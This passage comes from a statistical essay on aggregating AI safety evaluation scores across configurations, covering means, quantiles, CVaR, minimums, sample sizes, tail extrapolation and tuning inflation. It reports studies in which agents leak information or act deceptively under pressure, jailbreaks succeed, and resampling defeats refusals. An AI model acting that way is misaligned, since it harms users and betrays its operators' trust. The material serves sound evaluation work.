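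The scorecard also includes the number of requests per extra unsafe answer. Gringras reports a pooled figure of 14 for map-reduce. This is the reciprocal of a mean drop of 7.3 points, which weights each benchmark by its number of questions. If the four benchmarks had equal weight, the drop would be about 5 points, or one extra unsafe answer in about 20 requests.

The scorecard's colours suggest a different summary. An entry is green if the score falls by no more than 2 points, amber if it falls by 2 to 5, and red if it falls further. A company that refuses to release a model with any red entry applies the minimum to changes in the score. One that tolerates a few red entries uses something close to a quantile.

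If a company publishes every score but doesn't name its rule for summarising them, it can choose the rule after seeing the results. Suppose it requires a safety score of at least 0.65. DeepSeek scored about 0.70 with direct calls, 0.71 with both ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold, and 0.55 with map-reduce. The model would pass if the company used the mean, which is 0.67, but fail if it used the minimum.

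## Which configurations count, and how far safety moves between them

A developer who has chosen the mean or the minimum still has to decide which configurations it covers. Much of the disagreement about summaries starts with this decision, because it affects each summary differently.

### What each summary depends on

The mean depends on the exposure weights. A broken configuration that accounts for 0.1% of use can lower the mean by at most 0.001. The minimum depends only on which configurations are in the reference set, so the same broken configuration would determine the minimum even if nobody used that configuration. The lower quantile and CVaR depend on both, because the weights determine how much of the tail each bad configuration fills.

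Suppose an evaluator adds to the 20 equally weighted configurations of methods A, B and C. The additions could be 20 easy configurations in which every method scores 0.99, or one broken configuration in which every method scores 0, perhaps because the scaffold deletes the safety instructions. Each table cell lists the results for A, B and C in that order, with α = 10%. CVaR uses the weighted formula because 10% of 21 is not a whole number.

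| Summary | Original 20 | With 20 easy configurations | With one broken configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.931, 0.920, 0.922 | 0.961, 0.955, 0.956 | 0.887, 0.876, 0.878 |
| Lower quantile | 0.40, 0.92, 0.97 | 0.99, 0.92, 0.97 | 0.40, 0.92, 0.97 |
| CVaR | 0.40, 0.92, 0.485 | 0.695, 0.92, 0.728 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.05 |
| Minimum | 0.40, 0.92, 0 | 0.40, 0.92, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Adding the easy configurations raises every mean but doesn't change any minimum. It also moves A from last place to first when the methods are ranked by the quantile, because A's two failing configurations now make up 5% of the set instead of 10%. Adding the broken configuration lowers each mean by about 0.04 and sets every minimum to 0, so all the methods tie on the minimum.

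An evaluator can add easy configurations without meaning to mislead anyone, for example by testing ten temperatures close to the default because they take little effort to run. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, warn that it is easy, and very common, to choose test tasks that favour particular algorithms.

### Who picks the setting

The right reference set depends on who picks the setting and what that person knows. Method A scores 0.99 in 18 configurations and 0.40 in two, so the right summary figure for it can differ greatly between users.

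Chance sometimes determines the configuration. If it is drawn anew for each request, good and bad draws average out, and the mean, 0.931 for A, describes what users get. If it is drawn only once, as with the training seed of a released model, a quantile or CVaR across seeds better shows how bad the outcome could be.

A developer who chooses the configuration can ship a good one, so the relevant score is the one for that configuration, about 0.99 for A. Measuring it again on new prompts removes the part of the score that came from luck in tuning.

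Customers usually choose settings for speed, cost or the quality of the answers, and many never measure safety. Fraser and colleagues think that most well-intentioned developers who fine-tune a model don't know that they are deploying a less safe one. Customers also tend to keep the same setting for months, so one with a failing setting gets 0.40 every day and gains nothing from other customers' 0.99. This favours a quantile or CVaR across customers, and CVaR is better if the size of the failures matters. The weights should reflect what customers choose, because if a failing setting is the cheapest, far more than 10% of customers may use it.

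An adversary looks for the settings where a method fails, so the relevant figure is the minimum over everything the adversary can reach, which is 0.40 for A. The search can be very short. Larsen collected 20 answers for each of 3,504 pairs of prompt and model. In 454 pairs, about 13%, at least one answer fully complied. For these pairs, an attacker would need a median of two attempts, and five would be enough for 69% of them. The other 87% of pairs never produced full compliance in 20 attempts, so repetition alone may never defeat some refusals.

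Who controls a setting depends on the product. The developer of a chat application may fix the temperature, a business customer may set it through the API, and someone who has downloaded the model can change it at will. A company that sells the same model in all three forms therefore needs three reference sets.

### The weighting game

When nobody knows how much weight each configuration should get, evaluators often weight them all equally. This gives extra influence to anything that appears in several versions. In the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, four of the 15 tasks were variations on a pinball game, so pinball would have had 27% of the weight in an equally weighted mean.

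Jordan and colleagues derive their weights from a game between two players, an idea they adapted from Balduzzi and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. One player picks an algorithm i and wants a high payoff.
2. The opponent picks a task j and a reference algorithm k, and wants a low payoff.
3. The payoff is the probability that a random run of i on task j does at least as well as a random run of k on the same task.
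4. Both players can randomise their choices. At equilibrium, neither can do better by changing the probabilities, and the opponent's probabilities qⱼₖ become the weights.

The final score of algorithm i is:

score of i = sum over all j and k of [ qⱼₖ × payoff(i, j, k) ]

The reference algorithm puts the tasks on a common scale. Rewards in one task might range from 0 to 1 and in another from 1,000 to 1,001, but a probability always lies between 0 and 1. The opponent also chooses the reference, so no algorithm can benefit from a flattering comparison.

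Such scores can be very uncertain. Jordan and colleagues measured task performance, not safety, and ran each of 11 algorithms 10,000 times on each task. Even with that many runs, the most cautious confidence intervals separated only the top two algorithms from the rest. This is partly because the weights come from the same noisy results as the scores, so they are uncertain too.

Safety scores already share a scale, so a safety version of the game needs no reference method. Suppose a developer is comparing only A and C, which fail in different configurations. The opponent ignores the 17 configurations in which both methods do well, puts 63.46% of the weight on A's two failing configurations and puts 36.54% on C's failing one:

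- A: 0.6346 × 0.40 + 0.3654 × 0.99 = 0.616
- C: 0.6346 × 0.97 + 0.3654 × 0 = 0.616

With any other weights, one method would score above 0.616, and the first player would pick it. The minimum is each method's score in its own worst configuration, 0.40 for A and 0 for C, whereas the game uses the same weights for both methods.

Adding copies of a configuration no longer changes the result. Ten versions of A's failing configurations would share the same 63.46% of the weight, and extra easy configurations would still get none. Balduzzi and colleagues see this as the main advantage, because evaluators can include every test they have without first arguing about which ones are redundant. When they reweighted published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari games this way, a human player tied with the best programs. They concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs.

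This property is also a weakness. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the opponent may judge agents on only a few tasks, ignoring most of the data, and that evaluators can't give important tasks more weight. In the example, three of the 20 configurations determine the result. An evaluator who cares most about one of the other 17 can't increase its influence by testing it more often.

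The weights also depend on which methods are compared. If B is added, the first player always picks it, because it scores 0.92 everywhere. The opponent can then use any weights that keep A and C at or below 0.92, which means putting at least 11.9% of the weight on configurations where A fails and at least 5.2% on those where C fails. A's score can be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.92, depending on the weights chosen.

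When there are multiple equilibria, Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with the most evenly spread weights, as measured by Shannon entropy. In this example, that brings back the problem of copies. If the evaluator spreads the weights as evenly as possible over 20 separate configurations, all three methods tie at 0.92. If the evaluator first groups the configurations into those where A fails, those where C fails and the rest, A scores 0.79 and C scores 0.65. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) explain that Shannon entropy counts every copy as a separate option, and they propose a measure that recognises copies. They use it in a three-player game where two players pick language models and the third picks a prompt.

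The game is most useful for comparing methods when evaluators can't agree on weights. It is a poor forecast of harm, because ordinary users don't choose their settings to lower the score of whichever method is ahead. It also doesn't describe an attacker, who faces only the deployed method and can go straight to its worst setting.

### Four studies of variation in safety

Experimental data show how much the reference set matters. Larsen's experiment varied the most familiar settings, temperature and seed. On average across four models, 7.8% of prompts changed label between seeds at temperature 0 (4.9% to 12.0% depending on the model), and 19.4% did at temperature 1 (12.6% to 23.6%). These figures include changes between refusal and partial help. Across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once, but only 11.4% did if partial help counted as refusal.

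Larsen also estimated how often a single test misrepresents a model's usual response to a prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, one randomly chosen answer had a different label from the majority of the 20 answers in about 7.5% of cases. When the temperature was fixed, one answer's label differed from the majority of five in 1.3% of cases at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. A single test at temperature 0 is therefore fairly reliable for that setting, but it is weak evidence of how a product behaves at a higher temperature.

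Fraser and colleagues saved 150 versions of their fine-tuned models, covering different seeds and one to five passes through the training data, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. Training itself had a larger effect than the nine-point gap they found between seeds. Every model they fine-tuned on harmless answers written by people fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests than the original model. The small Llama model lost much less of its safety when they trained it on its own answers to the same questions, so most of the loss seems to come from the new content or format of the answers.

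*Workerville* (Luo, Mao et al., 2026) varied an AI agent's working environment. The agent had 210 office tasks to complete, such as financial work or scheduling, in which it could leak information, take destructive actions, or do deceptive or careless work. Each configuration set three influences on the agent to positive, neutral or negative: messages from its supervisor, messages from other agents working alongside it, and its long-term memory. In the negative versions, the supervisor pressed for immediate results and asked the agent to skip approvals, the other agents recommended shortcuts, and the memory contained resentment or accounts of earlier shortcuts.

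The researchers chose 16 of the 27 possible combinations and tested six models in each. On average, the models disclosed information without authorisation in 16.5% of the relevant tasks when all three influences were neutral. The rate was 2.4% in the safest configuration and 63.6% in the least safe. Each model attempted each task once per configuration, at temperature 0, so these data don't show how much the results vary between runs.

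*Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) tested 48 configurations of the safeguards around a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. The configurations combined four optional warnings in the model's instructions with three filter modes. Each configuration received 50 requests for malware and 50 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. Depending on the configuration, 38% to 60% of the malware requests and 88% to 100% of the jailbreaks succeeded.

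### Spread from measurement

Some of this variation comes from testing on a limited number of prompts. With 50 prompts, a success rate near 47% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the standard deviation of about 5 points across configurations in Abdulkadir's malware results. Using the same prompts for every configuration removes part of the error from comparisons between them, but much of the difference between the best and worst may still be noise.

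The filter modes also have misleading names. The "mild" filter blocked an answer if a classifier rated it at least 50% likely to be harmful, while the "strict" filter required at least 80%, so the strict filter was more permissive. The malware results fit this: on average, about 50% of requests succeeded without a filter, 47% with the strict filter and 44% with the mild one.

Even 44% is suspiciously high. The mild filter replaced every answer that the classifier scored above the threshold with a refusal, and the same classifier then judged the final result, so hardly any attacks should have succeeded. The classifier scores the request and the answer together, so it probably flagged many refusals because the request was harmful. Abdulkadir acknowledges that using one classifier as both filter and judge can bias the results. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that every configuration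 was unsafe.

Changing how the judge is set up can change the results substantially, even when the system under test stays the same. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 versions of a judge model's instructions, and the measured rate of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across the six models tested, most of the variation came from rewording the instructions without changing their structure or meaning. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* found that technical details, such as message format and the model's numerical precision, can also noticeably change how often an attack appears to succeed.

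This noise doesn't seem to explain all of Larsen's results. Two judges from different companies both labelled answers from two models, and they agreed on 89.1% of them. When Larsen kept only the answers they agreed on, the share of prompts with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Dropping the disputed answers may also have removed real changes in borderline cases, so the difference isn't a clean estimate of the judges' errors.

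### How common the bad settings were

Methods A and C are hard to summarise because a few of their configurations are bad and many are good. None of the four studies found this pattern. Harmless fine-tuning made all of Fraser and colleagues' models less safe, so any summary across the five seeds would have revealed the problem. In Larsen's data, temperature had little effect on the average rate of full compliance. Instability depended more on the subject of the prompt. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, which was true of 89% of the copyright requests and none of the requests about self-harm.

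Bad configurations were common in Workerville, where nine of the 16 had an average disclosure rate above 45%. But the researchers deliberately included at least one negative influence in 12 of the 16, so this share doesn't measure how often real agents work under such conditions. The table converts the disclosure rates, averaged over the six models, into safety scores and shows how much the reference set matters. The tail fraction is 10%.

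| Reference set | Mean | Lower quantile | CVaR | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 configurations | 0.617 | 0.398 | 0.377 | 0.364 |
| The 12 with a negative influence | 0.512 | 0.398 | 0.370 | 0.364 |
| The 4 without one | 0.930 | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.835 |

Within each row, the quantile, CVaR and minimum are almost the same. Replacing the 12 configurations with the other four changes every figure by more than 0.4. The choice of reference set therefore matters far more here than the choice between CVaR and the minimum.

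These studies can't rule out rare failures. The largest set had 48 configurations, and most sets covered a few settings that the researchers already suspected were important. A configuration that fails because of an unusual combination of settings could easily be missing from these sets.

The lowest safety score can also come from a configuration that does not look the most hostile. In Workerville, average disclosure was between 58.9% and 63.6% with two negative influences, but 52.3% with all three. An evaluator who tested only the most hostile configuration would have reported a minimum safety score (one minus the disclosure rate) of 0.477 instead of 0.364. Adding a supportive supervisor and cautious colleagues to a negative memory also raised disclosure by 9.5 percentage points. Luo and colleagues suggest that a third negative influence may add little pressure or may conflict with the other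 two, but they did not test this.

### Whether the same settings were bad for every model

In Workerville, configurations that were bad for one model were often bad for others. Luo and colleagues ranked the 16 configurations by disclosure rate for each model. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two models have the same order, was between 0.67 and 0.99 for every pair. One configuration, with two negative influences, was the worst for four of the six models. The rankings agreed less for deceptive or careless work, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.90.

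The exceptions matter for anyone who relies on the minimum. HY-3, a model from Tencent, did worst with a negative memory and a supportive supervisor, a combination that an evaluator searching for the worst case might well have skipped. HY-3 was also much safer overall. Even in its worst configuration, it disclosed information in 22.5% of tasks, compared with 29.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when every influence was neutral.

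Temperature affected models differently too. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, raising it from 0 to 0.7 always increased the average share of unsafe requests that the Llama models fulfilled, but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. In Larsen's experiments, the instability of Llama 3.1 8B kept growing up to temperature 1, whereas that of Qwen3-8B hardly changed above 0.3. Gringras found that the same scaffold could make one model safer and another less safe. Settings that caused trouble for earlier models are a good place to start testing a new one, but testing them can't replace a search for the new model's own weak points.

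### Whether ordinary users would meet them

Everyday chatbot users encounter the kind of variation Larsen measured, because products commonly run at temperatures above 0. They would notice it only if they asked for something harmful, and most would see only one answer without knowing that another attempt might have gone differently.

The fine-tuning results are more relevant to business customers. Fraser and colleagues used ordinary instruction data, a common training technique and small models that a company could adapt on its own hardware. A customer could reproduce their results by accident, and this would affect everyone who used the customer's product, even though those users hadn't chosen any settings.

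Workerville is harder to judge. Impatient supervisors are common, but the negative supervisor in the experiment could also ask the agent directly to disclose restricted material, which is closer to an order than to pressure. With everything else neutral, negative colleagues produced an average disclosure rate of 23.4%, and a negative memory produced one of 40.9%. An agent that works for months could build up such a memory without anyone intending it. An attacker who can write to the agent's memory could also create one, and the exposure weights from ordinary use would then no longer apply.

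## How many configurations each summary needs

Tail estimates from small samples are noisy, so a developer may not be able to do enough runs to learn how bad the worst configurations are, even if those configurations matter most.

### The cost of a mean and of a tail

The mean score of a random sample of n configurations has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation between configurations. With σ = 0.05 and n = 20, the standard error is about 0.011 and the 95% interval is about ±0.023. With three configurations, the interval would be ±0.12, partly because three scores give a poor estimate of σ.

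Twenty configurations provide much less information about the tail than about the mean. At α = 5%, CVaR from 20 configurations is just the minimum, because the worst 5% is a single configuration. If scores were normally distributed, large-sample formulas imply that the 5% quantile would need about 4.5 times as many configurations as the mean to reach the same standard error, and CVaR about 6 times as many.

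The difference is far larger when a few configurations fail badly. Suppose 98% of configurations score 0.95 and 2% score 0.40, with no measurement error. The true mean is 0.939 and the true CVaR at 5% is 0.73. But the worst 5% of a sample of 20 is a single configuration, so the estimated CVaR is 0.40 if the sample includes a bad configuration and 0.95 if it doesn't. For a standard error of 0.02, the mean needs 15 configurations and CVaR needs about 5,900. CVaR at 5% is 20 times as sensitive as the mean to the share of bad configurations, so it needs 20² = 400 times as many.

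A developer may only want to know whether bad configurations exist. If a share p of them is bad, n random tests include at least one bad configuration with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of bad configurations | Chance that 20 tests include one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 2% | 33% | 149 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

The 59 in the second row is the sample size for the simplest tolerance bound. Finding the true minimum takes a larger sample than finding one bad configuration. If exactly one of 10,000 configurations is the worst, a random sample must include 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of containing it.

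Whether a developer can afford 149 tests depends on which settings vary. Most developers can afford to generate the 14,900 answers needed to test 149 combinations of temperature and system prompt on 100 requests each, but testing 149 learning rates requires a separate training run for each.

### Bad minimums from noise alone

Suppose all 20 configurations have a true score of 0.95, and the developer measures each one on 100 independent test cases. Each measured score has a standard error of about 0.022, and the expected lowest score is about 0.91. There is a 44% chance that at least one configuration scores 0.90 or less, even though none is worse than the others.

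More configurations make the problem worse. With 149 equally good configurations, the expected minimum falls to about 0.88, so a developer who tests many configurations to find rare failures will also find more false ones.

As with CVaR, the remedy is to retest the lowest-scoring configurations on new test cases. The retest should also use new seeds, since the old seeds could reproduce the same bad luck. If the developer reruns the five lowest on 500 new cases each, the expected lowest of the new scores is about 0.94. The whole procedure takes 4,500 answers. Dividing 4,500 answers equally among all 20 configurations would give an expected minimum of about 0.92.

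Rerunning only the configurations with low scores misses bad ones that scored well by luck the first time. A configuration with a true score of 0.85 has about a 3% chance of scoring 0.92 or more on 100 cases, and with a score that high it might not be rerun.

### Seeds nested within configurations

With one run per configuration, a developer can't tell whether a low score comes from the configuration or the seed. A nested design solves this by running every configuration with several seeds. If N configurations each have R seeds, then:

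variance of the overall mean = (1/N) × ( variance between configurations + variance between seeds / R )

To separate the two variances, the developer first averages the variance between seeds within each configuration. Seed noise also spreads out the configurations' average scores, so the developer subtracts its contribution:

variance between configurations = variance of the configurations' averages − variance between seeds / R

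Suppose a developer tests 20 configurations with five seeds each. The configurations' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.054, and scores from different seeds of the same configuration have a standard deviation of 0.045. The variance between configurations is then 0.054² − 0.045²/5 = 0.0025, so the true standard deviation between them is 0.05. With one seed each, the scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.067, and the developer might have attributed all of that variation to the settings.

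In this example, the standard error of the mean is 0.012. A common mistake is to treat the 100 runs as 100 independent results, which gives about 0.007. However, if the 20 configurations are the whole reference set, only seed noise matters, and the standard error is 0.0045.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same errors in a study of programming ability, not safety. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems, with two versions of the instructions. Problems take the place of configurations in their formula. Intervals that pooled all the runs were typically about half the correct width for claims about new problems and about twice the correct width for claims about those 99. With correct intervals, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking.

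### Dividing a fixed budget

If every run takes the same resources, the mean is most precise with one seed per configuration, because adding a configuration reduces both parts of the variance, while adding a seed reduces only one. In the example above, 100 configurations with one seed each would give a standard error of 0.0067 instead of 0.012.

Zhou and colleagues calculated that, for the median model, even unlimited repeated runs would have narrowed the interval by only 14%, because about 80% of problems gave the same result in all five runs. They tested at a temperature of 0.3, and repeats would probably help more at higher temperatures.

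Repeats become worthwhile when setting up a configuration costs much more than running it again:

best number of seeds = √( (variance between seeds / variance between configurations) × (cost of a new configuration / cost of a run) )

If training a model with a new learning rate takes 100 times as much compute as testing it once, and the variances are the same as in the example, the best number of tests per trained model is about nine, each with a different sampling seed. A new training seed requires another training run, so it takes about as much compute as a new configuration.

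The developer needs two or three runs per configuration to estimate seed noise, even when repeats barely improve the estimate of the mean. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends a small pilot study to find the sources of variance before spending the rest of the budget. On 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice of language models to judge the answers accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and repeated calls accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three versions of their instructions, without repeats, cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A much larger design with eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

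The tail needs a different division, because seed noise makes the lowest scores too low as well as less precise. Banks face the same problem when they simulate many market scenarios and must estimate the loss in each one with further simulations. According to *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020), the bias of such an estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/R and its variance in proportion to 1/N. The mean squared error is therefore roughly:

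error = a/R² + b/N, where a and b are constants and N × R is the total number of runs

The error is smallest when the number of seeds per configuration, R, grows with the cube root of the budget and the number of configurations, N, grows with the budget to the power 2/3. *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) notes that this rule needs no assumption about how the result depends on the scenario. With eight times the budget, a developer should test four times as many configurations with twice as many seeds each. The rule doesn't determine the initial split, so 1,000 runs could mean 100 configurations with ten seeds each or 500 with two.

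Running the same number of seeds for every configuration also wastes runs, since a configuration that scores 0.99 hardly needs a second run to show it is above 0.90. *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (2022) describes a sequential method that gives scenarios different numbers of repeats. Multiplying the budget by 1,000 reduces the squared error in the estimated probability of a large loss about 250-fold with this method and 100-fold with equal repeats.

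The best way to divide runs between new configurations and repeats also depends on how bad the failures are. Suppose a developer can do 400 runs of 100 cases each, and 2% of configurations score 0.40 while the rest score 0.95. One run is enough to recognise a score of 0.40, so testing 400 configurations once each is almost certain to reveal a failure, while testing 20 configurations 20 times each has only a 33% chance. If the bad configurations score 0.88 instead, about four of the expected eight will score 0.88 or lower in their single run, along with about two good ones by chance. The developer can then rerun those six. Since hyperparameters usually change results more than seeds do, testing many configurations once and repeating only the lowest scorers seems the best default.

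### How many trials researchers needed

Reinforcement learning experiments suggest that the usual number of runs is too low even for comparing means. In *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple tasks to establish their true performance. They then drew small samples from these results to see what a researcher with fewer runs would have concluded. The data cover only task performance.

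With 100 seeds per pairing and equally weighted tasks, the 95% intervals were about 0.15 wide on a scale where most scores fall between 0 and 1. With weights from an adversarial game like the one described earlier, they were about 0.18 wide. The researchers used the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, and they advise against relying on it with fewer than 100 seeds. Highly cited papers often use between one and five seeds, but identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands unless one was clearly better on every task.

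Jordan, White and colleagues conclude that rigorous comparisons are often impractical and that researchers should do more experiments that explain how an algorithm works. For safety, this could mean finding out why one configuration fails and then predicting which others will fail for the same reason.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often small samples lead to wrong conclusions. They ran four algorithms on six tasks, 250 times with each setting, and used the results to simulate 10,000 papers. With three runs per setting, between 7% and 54% of the papers ranked the algorithms wrongly, depending on the task. With 30 runs, up to 22% did, and with 100, at most 1%. To save computation, they propose a few runs for every setting and many more for the chosen one. A safety evaluator could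 use the same two stages but use the extra runs on the lowest-scoring settings.

These numbers don't apply directly to safety, because the number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. Separating methods whose means differ by 0.01 may take hundreds of runs. Methods A and B differ by 0.52 in the configurations where A fails, so a single test there would be enough to separate them. When failures are rare but severe, the main difficulty is finding a configuration where the method fails.

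### Searching for bad settings

An evaluator can use earlier results to decide what to test next, instead of sampling at random. TamperBench's automated search for harmful attack settings did this. A search relies on bad settings resembling one another, so that moving towards lower scores eventually leads to the worst ones. If a failure is isolated, the scores of nearby settings don't help to find it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, add that a search can look in the wrong place or stop at a setting that is only the worst in its neighbourhood. It can also find failures too rare to matter in practice.

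A search also doesn't show how common the failures are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that searches for harmful prompts show where and how a model fails, but not how probable such a prompt is. A low score from a search can support a claim about the minimum, but the average of the scores found by the search is neither the mean nor the CVaR of the reference set.

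Importance sampling can turn some searches into estimates. The evaluator tests suspicious settings more often than they occur and then gives each result a weight that corrects for this:

weight = probability of the setting in real use / probability of the setting in the test

Suppose unusual settings account for 2% of use, and an evaluator draws 50 of 100 tests from them. Each result from an unusual setting has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. If 30 of those 50 tests fail and none of the other 50 do, the estimated failure rate in real use is 30 × 0.04 / 100 = 1.2%. An ordinary sample of 100 would include only about two unusual settings.

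The method requires both probabilities, so the evaluator again needs the exposure weights. It also fails if the test never includes a group of bad settings, because weighting can't make up for missing results.

### Extrapolating beyond the tested settings

Extrapolation uses the pattern among the worst tested cases to predict worse ones that nobody has tested. Jones and colleagues did this for prompts. They estimated the probability p that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, even if it usually produced a refusal, and converted it into a score:

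ψ = −log( −log p )

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums, suggests that the highest values of ψ often rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. A line was fitted to the ten highest scores and extended.

To apply the method to configurations, suppose that in a test of 1,000, one in 100 has a failure rate of at least 2% and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 5%. Then ψ rises from −1.36 to −1.10, or by 0.27 for each factor of ten. If this linear trend continues, the worst configuration in 10,000 would have a failure rate of about 10%, and the worst in 100,000 about 17%.

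Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For requests about dangerous substances, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

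Another of their experiments varied the system prompt, which is closer to varying a configuration. They generated 100,000 system prompts that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average. When no tested system prompt had reached a probability of 0.5, which is when a forecast is most useful, the average error was 0.14, modestly better than the simpler method's 0.18.

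The method assumes that tested and untested cases come from the same distribution and that the worst tested cases already follow the same pattern as the most extreme ones. The second assumption is doubtful for configurations. If 98% of configurations vary smoothly around 0.95 and the rest score 0.40 because the scaffold deletes the safety instructions, no curve fitted to the first group will predict the scores of the second.

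Small samples can also suggest a pattern that isn't there. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Luca Zhou (2026) estimated the tail index of toxicity scores for models' answers. The index describes how quickly extreme values become rarer. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Detecting a true difference of 0.10 would take about 31,400 prompts per model. The toxicity scores had an upper limit of 1, and scores clustered near that limit distorted the estimates until Zhou changed the scale. Safety scores have limits at 0 and 1, so they could cause the same problem.

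Safety training can make extrapolation harder. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that training can lower every risk score by the same factor without changing the tail's shape, in which case a forecast may still underestimate the worst case. The paper proposes training the model to make its tail easier to forecast.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates the rate of failures that safety training has made too rare to count. It shifts the model along the direction in which fine-tuning changed it until failures become common, measures their rate there, and extrapolates back to the unshifted model. On several targets, importance sampling missed the true rate by orders of magnitude, and extrapolation came much closer. But the uncertainty grows with the distance extrapolated, and the evidence covers only one model and a few short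 programming tasks.

### Failures that no search finds

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to estimate the probability of failures without finding an example. Its work concerns rare inputs to one fixed model, not configurations. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers an AI engineering assistant that must never propose anything catastrophic. Testers may never find a request that leads to a catastrophe, but their way of writing requests could still have a tiny chance of producing such a request.

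The idea is to estimate that chance from the model's internal structure. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active together, and each is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling. More generally, the researchers approximate the distribution of activity layer by layer, using each layer's distribution to calculate the next, and then estimate the probability of catastrophe from the final distribution.

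The estimate's weak point is its assumption that values inside the network are independent. The researchers describe a network whose first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no value and whose second layer recalculates it and checks that the two results agree. They always do, but a method that assumes the values are independent puts the chance of agreement at 50%. The estimate also applies only to the chosen distribution of inputs, so it can miss a dangerous request that the testers' process would never generate.

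Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this approach on three very small language models. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular word fragment the model's top prediction. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion and came from about 4 billion runs of the model, while each method could use only about 65,000. Importance sampling did best, methods based on the model's internal activity came second, and ordinary sampling was almost useless.

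Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs, while the best earlier method based on internal activity tended to overestimate. Their own method splits a rare event into more common steps, so a one-in-a-million chance might become six successive one-in-ten chances. In two of the three models, it did better than the earlier method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate, so a developer deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer it.

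Some of this could carry over to configurations. A system prompt is part of the model's input, so the method can be applied directly to a distribution over system prompts. But a different learning rate produces a different network, and the analysis would have to be redone for each one.

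## How tuning inflates each summary

All these sample sizes assume that an evaluator draws configurations at random and reports whatever they score. Developers more often try several configurations, keep the best one and publish its score. That score is usually too high because it is partly due to luck, even when the summary is a cautious one such as the minimum.

### Ten equally good configurations

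A measured score is the true score plus noise. Picking the highest measured score favours configurations that are better, but it also favours those whose noise was positive. On average, the winner's measured score is therefore higher than its true score, even if every score was unbiased before the choice. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a term from auction theory.

Let F(x) be the probability that one measured score is at most x. The best of n independent scores is at most x only if all n of them are, so:

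probability that the best of n scores is at most x = F(x)ⁿ

Suppose ten configurations all have a true score of 0.90, and their measured scores vary independently from run to run, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03. If F(x) is the probability that one measured score is at most x, then the median of the highest of the ten scores is the x at which F(x)¹⁰ = 0.5, which means F(x) = 0.933. This point is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, at 0.945.

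Running three seeds per configuration and comparing the means reduces the noise to 0.03/√3, or 0.017. The median winning score falls to 0.926, so tripling the number of runs removes less than half of the inflation.

A cautious developer might instead choose the configuration whose worst seed is best. The worst of three seeds is above x with probability (1 − F(x))³, so the best of ten such scores is at most x with probability [1 − (1 − F(x))³]¹⁰. The median of this best score is 0.907. On three fresh seeds, the same configuration's worst score has a median of 0.875. The published minimum is therefore too high by 0.032, which puts it above the true mean.

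The table gives the median result for the winner when every configuration has a true score of 0.90.

| Configurations tried | One seed | Mean of three seeds | Worst of three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.900 |
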